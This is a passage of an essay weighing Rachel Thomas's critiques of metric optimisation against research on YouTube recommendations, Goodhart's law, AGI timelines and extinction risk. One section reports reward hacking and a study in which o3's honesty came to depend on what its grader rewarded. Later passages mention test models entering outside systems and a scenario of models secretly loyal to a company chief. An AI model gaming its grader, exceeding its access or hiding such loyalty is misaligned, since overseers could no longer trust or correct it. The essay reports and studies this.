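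Later studies mostly go against the stronger claim about radicalisation. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos, and people who watched such videos tended to seek out similar material elsewhere online. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, tracked 1,181 people in 2020. Extremist channels had a small audience of people who were already high in racial and gender resentment and usually subscribed to the channels. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to anyone else.

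Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) give Thomas more support in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Using 100,000 automated accounts, they found that the longer an account followed YouTube's recommendations, the more it was recommended extremist and conspiratorial channels, especially if it had a far-right viewing history. These channels were still a small share of all recommendations. Because the accounts were automated, the study can show what YouTube recommends but not whether real people follow those recommendations.

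YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" material, so data from 2020 can't rule out that its algorithm radicalised viewers in earlier years. Even so, the evidence no longer supports saying that recommendations radicalised large numbers of ordinary viewers. Thomas's argument about metrics requires only that the recommendations that increased watch time were not always good ones, and YouTube's own policy suggests that they weren't. Bartolo and Thomas point out in *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (2022) that the company decided not to recommend borderline videos however much engagement they attract.

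### Three remedies, and how far they reach

Thomas and Uminsky propose using a slate of metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect.

Thomas uses diversity at a technology company as an example of when to look at several metrics. The hiring rate is of little use if the people hired soon leave, so she would also look at promotion, retention, share ownership and the number of harassment victims silenced by legal agreements. She advises against combining these into a single score.

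In *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), David Manheim, who studies how measurement goes wrong, cites Thomas and Uminsky's paper and examines this kind of remedy in more detail. He gives a good reason for adding measures: if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, then science, art and sport count for nothing. Thomas had seen this happen in Texas, which began judging schools by test results in the 1990s. Her younger brother's middle school cancelled his art, music and gym classes to make time for practice questions. But Manheim warns that more metrics don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more subjects won't stop a teacher who changes answer sheets, and it takes even more time from lessons.

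The case for qualitative accounts comes partly from the humanities essay, which Louisa Bartolo wrote with Thomas, with Bartolo as first author. They imagine a study of whether AI makes doctors less attentive. Researchers track eye contact and find no difference on average, but in interviews some patients say their doctor was less attentive and others say more. Both results can be true, and the average hides the patients who got less attention. Bartolo and Thomas also contrast a claim by Netflix employees, that recommendations influence about 80% of hours streamed, with research in which fewer than one in five adults said they relied mainly on recommendations to choose films. The two figures measure different things, and the essay acknowledges that people may not notice what influences them. It also concedes that Google and YouTube use far more than engagement, including a 172-page manual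 for people who rate search results, but replies that somebody still had to decide what "authoritative" means.

Interviews and human ratings also have problems. Manheim, who calls such judgements soft metrics, notes that people can game them by flattery and that they take time from other work. Still, patients' own reports exposed the gap in the English waiting times.

On involving the people affected, Thomas writes that most teachers could surely have foreseen the effects of judging them by test scores. She is probably right, but foresight is of limited use to people with no power over the decision. The humanities essay describes interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI inside companies. Some said their employers assessed their work on fairness by metrics related to revenue.

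All three remedies run into the same difficulty in training. Training requires a way to tell whether a small change to θ is an improvement, and ordinarily that takes a single number. Engineers at a video site could combine watch time with viewers' satisfaction ratings, say as 70% of one and 30% of the other, but this would create a new single target with new loopholes. They could instead maximise watch time on condition that satisfaction never falls below four out of five, but someone would have to choose that threshold. Interviews and consultation can inform the choice of weights, limits and training data, and can later help people decide whether to use the system, but they don't change how training itself works. Thomas and Uminsky's remedies are therefore mainly ways of choosing and reviewing AI systems.

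Manheim also recommends limiting maximisation by setting a standard that is good enough and stopping there, since many failures come from pushing too hard on a measure. He suggests keeping some metrics secret too, as machine learning does with hidden test sets. Secrecy suits a test of software better than a judgement about a person, because a teacher can't dispute a formula she isn't allowed to see. Manheim acknowledges that secrecy can harm fairness and trust. That harm would be serious for Thomas, who wants people to be able to contest decisions.

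Others now share her approach to review. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that reliance on leaderboards encourages developers to tune models to tests and neglect robustness in the real world. They want field tests and early consultation with people outside the developer, especially those an AI system may harm. This is a position paper, so it shows that the idea has spread but doesn't show that it works.

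### When the system games its own measure

In the cases so far, people game the metrics, but AI systems can do it too. AI safety researchers have long worried about reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known example, a program meant to win a boat race learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same point-scoring targets repeatedly, and never finished the course.

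Thomas and Uminsky knew this literature. They cite Victoria Krakovna's list of such incidents and a paper in which Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separate four ways for Goodhart's law to operate:

- A proxy is only roughly correlated with the goal, so the highest scorers are partly just lucky.
- The correlation breaks down at extreme values.
- The proxy never caused the goal, so raising it does nothing.
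- Someone with other aims exploits the measure.

Thomas and Uminsky also cite Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, a proposal for AI that doesn't maximise. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might plausibly take and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. Its expected harm is then at most ten times that of picking at random from all of those actions, which limits the damage if human-like actions are safe on average. This comes closer to changing the optimisation itself than any of the paper's three remedies. But they set reward hacking aside and concentrate on people and companies.

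That omission matters more now. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training teaches a model to aim for whatever its grader, the program or person that scores its answers, rewards. They trained two copies of a model on made-up articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while the company's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The other copy learned the reverse. If, hypothetically, the first copy then used the compact style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point gap would show how strongly the model favoured the grader's preference over the leadership's.

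They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preference for other authorities stayed comparatively flat. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they tried it on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack, and the gap rose from 33 points to 86.

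The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these results don't describe the product people used. Pleasing a grader also isn't the same as reward hacking, since a model can do it by behaving well. The findings still support Thomas's claim that optimisation makes the measure itself the target, and more literally than she had argued. They also create a problem for the slate of metrics, because a model that works out what each test rewards can do well on all of them.

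### Validation sets, enzymes and a child's dashboard

Thomas gave programmers practical advice on this before she had a theory of it. *How (and why) to create a good validation set* (2017) deals with models that look impressive in development and then fail completely in use. A validation set is data that developers hold back from training to check the model. If a shop wants to predict next month's sales and holds back random days from last year, the model can do well by estimating a Tuesday's sales from those of the Monday and Wednesday around it. Holding back the final month gives a more realistic score, because the model must then predict later sales from earlier ones, as it will in use.

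Even a good validation set can't catch errors in the answers everyone accepts as correct. It took a microbiologist to find the hundreds of mistakes in the enzyme paper. Looking back on her 2025 essay about the paper, *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, Thomas blamed incentives that reward flashy results rather than diligent checking, which means that scientists are also working to a metric.

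Thomas (2026) gave the most personal version of her argument in February 2026, in *I Don’t Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child*. It describes a meeting between an educational technology entrepreneur and parents who partly homeschool. One parent wanted a dashboard showing a child's proficiency in each area. Howard, Thomas's husband, said he actively did not want one, and she agrees. They would rather know whether their daughter gets absorbed in a novel or can't leave a piece of code until she has fixed it.

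Children can spend a whole year on popular American reading courses without finishing a novel, which Thomas blames on the habit of splitting subjects into testable skills. She adds that the share of nine-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 53% to 39% between 2012 and 2022. Smartphones and tablets also spread in those years, and she doesn't separate their effect from that of the teaching. She objects that many AI products for schools carry the same obsession with measurement further, but she doesn't want to take screens away.

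Thomas and Howard can do without a dashboard partly because they spend so much time with their daughter. An official responsible for thousands of pupils can't watch each of them read, and might never notice a failing school without some figures. Manheim would keep the figures but use them to find out who needs help, without attaching rewards. He shows how hard this is with the example of England, which introduced a short phonics check to identify six-year-olds at risk of struggling with reading. The check soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

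## Does worry about human extinction from AI distract from present harms?

Thomas has written far less about human extinction than about appeals or metrics. Her fullest statement on it is *Thoughts on OpenAI, reinforcement learning, and killer robots* (Thomas, July 2017). People kept asking her how fast.ai differed from OpenAI, since both were then non-profits that wanted to make AI more open. She answered that they differed in nearly every way, starting with OpenAI's $1 billion in backing from Elon Musk and others.

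Thomas called AGI "a very long-term goal". Many researchers thought the most likely route to it was reinforcement learning, in which a program takes a sequence of actions, receives a reward or a loss, and must learn which actions mattered. Thomas described this as hundreds of brilliant people teaching computers to beat Atari games. More practical AI was already changing medicine and farming, and doing damage. She found it hard to share Musk's fixation on killer robots "in a very distant future". She did not oppose theoretical research, but asked whether $1 billion for reinforcement learning was the best use of money without similar sums to address unemployment, inequality and biased algorithms, and to get AI to people in fields such as medicine and agriculture.

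That comparison is flawed because OpenAI's backers were paying for an attempt to build AGI, even though OpenAI said it wanted to keep AI from wiping out humanity. Someone who fears extinction could object to that spending even more strongly than Thomas did.

Her later remarks are brief. In her January 2019 essay on what scares her, she agreed with Jeff Dean of Google and the AI researcher Andrew Ng that warnings about sentient robots are overblown while other harms get too little attention. In May 2023 she titled an essay *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, which hints that some other risk is less real, but she didn't mention extinction in the text. In 2025 she wrote that she was still alarmed by the harm AI does in health care, employment and policing. She didn't explain in any of these pieces how worrying about extinction would make present harms worse.

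Howard, but not Thomas, co-wrote a fuller argument. On 30 May 2023, more than 100 AI professors and a number of AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. They wrote that if the signatories think today's systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee, they argued, the harms AI is already causing should come first. They also expected people to do terrible things with AI long before any AI went rogue, and thought the rules industry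 leaders proposed would give those leaders more power. They wanted extreme risks to stay in the discussion without dominating it.

Their either-or framing leaves out a danger that is some years away but takes years to prepare for. Brauner and Chan, who volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures, make this point in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argue that even 20 years is little time to set up global institutions, and that governments routinely plan for climate change over such periods.

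Joy Buolamwini, whose audit of face-analysis software Thomas often cites, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention away from the existing harms.

The argument as a whole holds only if concern about extinction takes attention or money from present harms, AGI is far off, and the two problems need different remedies.

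### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

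Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the result that best fits Buolamwini's worry.

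That result just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and their larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, that many tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four positive results by chance. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

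Extinction may be too weak a theme to draw much attention away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

But a rating given just after reading a few headlines can't show where foundations send their money or what legislators put in a bill, which is what Buolamwini was talking about. In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the AI safety side published an analysis of such evidence on an online forum.

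The grants the author found don't suggest that worry about extinction has reduced funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, though they set no timetable.

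The political evidence was more mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

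The author also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to tell apart from zero. The author called this weak evidence, since something outside the model could have affected both sets of searches. The evidence from grants has a similar limitation, because nobody knows how much the foundations would have given if the extinction statement had never appeared.

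Narayanan, who wrote the 2023 article with Lazar and Howard, has since abandoned the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his reaction to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, where he says he was "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He adds that worries about policy haven't come true either. He says that since Biden's order, people in AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together. The same post complains that AI ethics has hurt the case for acting on extinction by making "safety" an unwelcome word in Washington, but it offers no data.

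Individual researchers do have to choose what to work on, though. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about its medium-term future, because their essay on its medium-term future had become the most influential thing either had done. The change left two well-known critics of present-day AI with less time to write about it, although fear of extinction wasn't the cause.

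On this evidence, attention to extinction has not measurably damaged work on present harms, though it may have influenced funders or legislators in ways these studies would miss. The person who wrote the forum analysis later decided that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, since anyone who agreed on that would have little reason to argue about distraction.

### Is AGI far off?

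In 2017, Thomas attached no date to "very long-term", so nobody can check it as a forecast. But her description of the research is now outdated. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Thomas was also more optimistic about practical AI in the 2017 essay, which describes algorithms as more accurate than radiologists at diagnosing cancer and self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. By 2026 she was citing other people's hopes for radiology and self-driving cars as examples of failed predictions.

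Thomas's doubts about AutoML held up better. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Dean had predicted that all data scientists would be using Google's automated design searches by 2023, which didn't happen. Thomas was nervous about contradicting them in 2018, but her posts led to an invitation to give a keynote at a leading AutoML workshop. Her being right about AutoML is a poor guide to AGI, though, because transfer learning, the method she correctly expected to win, also underlies the language models that have improved so quickly since.

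In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) applies the same scepticism to AI that writes software. Vibe coding means having AI produce large amounts of complex code, often without intending anyone to read it. She compares it to gambling on a modern slot machine, which may return 15 cents on a 20-cent bet and play winning noises despite the five-cent loss. She argues that pages of new code can also feel like a win, because a programmer may not find out for weeks that the code is full of bugs or impossible to change.

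Her main evidence is a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. Thomas also wrote that forecasts from the leading laboratories have consistently overstated the pace of progress, and that people shouldn't stop developing their skills because of those forecasts. The essay is career advice and doesn't discuss extinction.

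Four weeks later, METR (2026) published newer results from 57 developers. AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part before, and by 4% for the newcomers. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a small slowdown. But METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

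Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI doesn't speed up six of them but cuts the other four to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68. If she submits only the six that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no time saved. But METR's view also relies on what developers said in conversation, and developers had misjudged their own speed the year before, so Thomas's warning about trusting such impressions still holds.

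The experiments with developers measure how much AI helps people. METR also tests what models can do alone, by measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in November with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

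Models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to Thomas's remark that "we have automated coding, but not software engineering".

Naam (2026) makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time, when extrapolated from METR's tests, is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. By his calculation, a model estimated to complete 33-hour tasks would complete only one-hour tasks with the same reliability in OpenAI's daily work.

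Forecasters have nevertheless tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd has long argued that AGI could arrive soon, and he chose which forecasts to score, but he reports that his own also underestimated progress.

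The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Thomas is therefore right that they overstate the pace, and one of her examples is a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of all code by late 2025. But she also calls such predictions "pure guesswork", whereas on Todd's scoring, someone who added up to a year to the leaders' timelines would have done better than most forecasters.

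In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Thomas complains about this kind of unaccountable company, but in this case the secrecy makes it harder to judge how close the danger is.

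Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive as early as 2027. They don't justify planning as if it were very distant, and Thomas's essays offer no other reason to do so. The objection that a harm is distant also applies to her own 2017 list of neglected problems, which included mass unemployment. Todd finds that AI had not yet had a large effect on employment by October 2026. It was still sensible to want to prepare for mass unemployment early, and people who worry about extinction make the same case for early preparation.

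### Do the two problems need different remedies?

Brauner and Chan think many harms from AI, present and future, have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They cite health software that used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how much care those patients needed. Thomas would recognise this as a problem with metrics. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Their example is the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme similarly pursued people for debts they didn't owe.

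They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and that companies shift spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. This shift would take money from research on making AI smarter, the kind whose budget Thomas questioned in 2017, and not from work on present harms.

Audits are the clearest example of a remedy that could address both present harms and extinction risk. They have already exposed bias in face-analysis software, and Brauner and Chan want auditors to also look for systems that escape human control. Loss of control is already a present concern too, since several companies reported in 2026 that models under test had entered real outside systems.

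Other remedies help with only one of the problems. Monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power would not have helped Tammy Dobbs when a faulty benefits program cut her care. She needed an appeal, which works only while somebody can still overrule the system. Some remedies could make the other problem worse. If a government let only a few approved companies train the most powerful models, it could monitor those companies more easily, but they would also gain the power that Lazar and colleagues feared.

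People who study catastrophic risk increasingly share that fear. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Todd co-founded, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describes how AI could leave a handful of people in control of a country. At present, anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a company the size of Amazon needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit by doing those people's work. Robodebt was a small step in that direction, because the government could issue unlawful debts without needing thousands of clerks to agree.

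Unlike Thomas's concern, Hadshar's depends on further progress in AI. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her scenarios also require safeguards that Thomas doesn't discuss. In one, the chief executive of an AI company has its models trained to be secretly loyal to him, and governments then buy those models to run their armies and offices. Citizens could appeal against individual decisions without ever discovering that the models were loyal to him, so somebody would have to inspect the models before governments used them.
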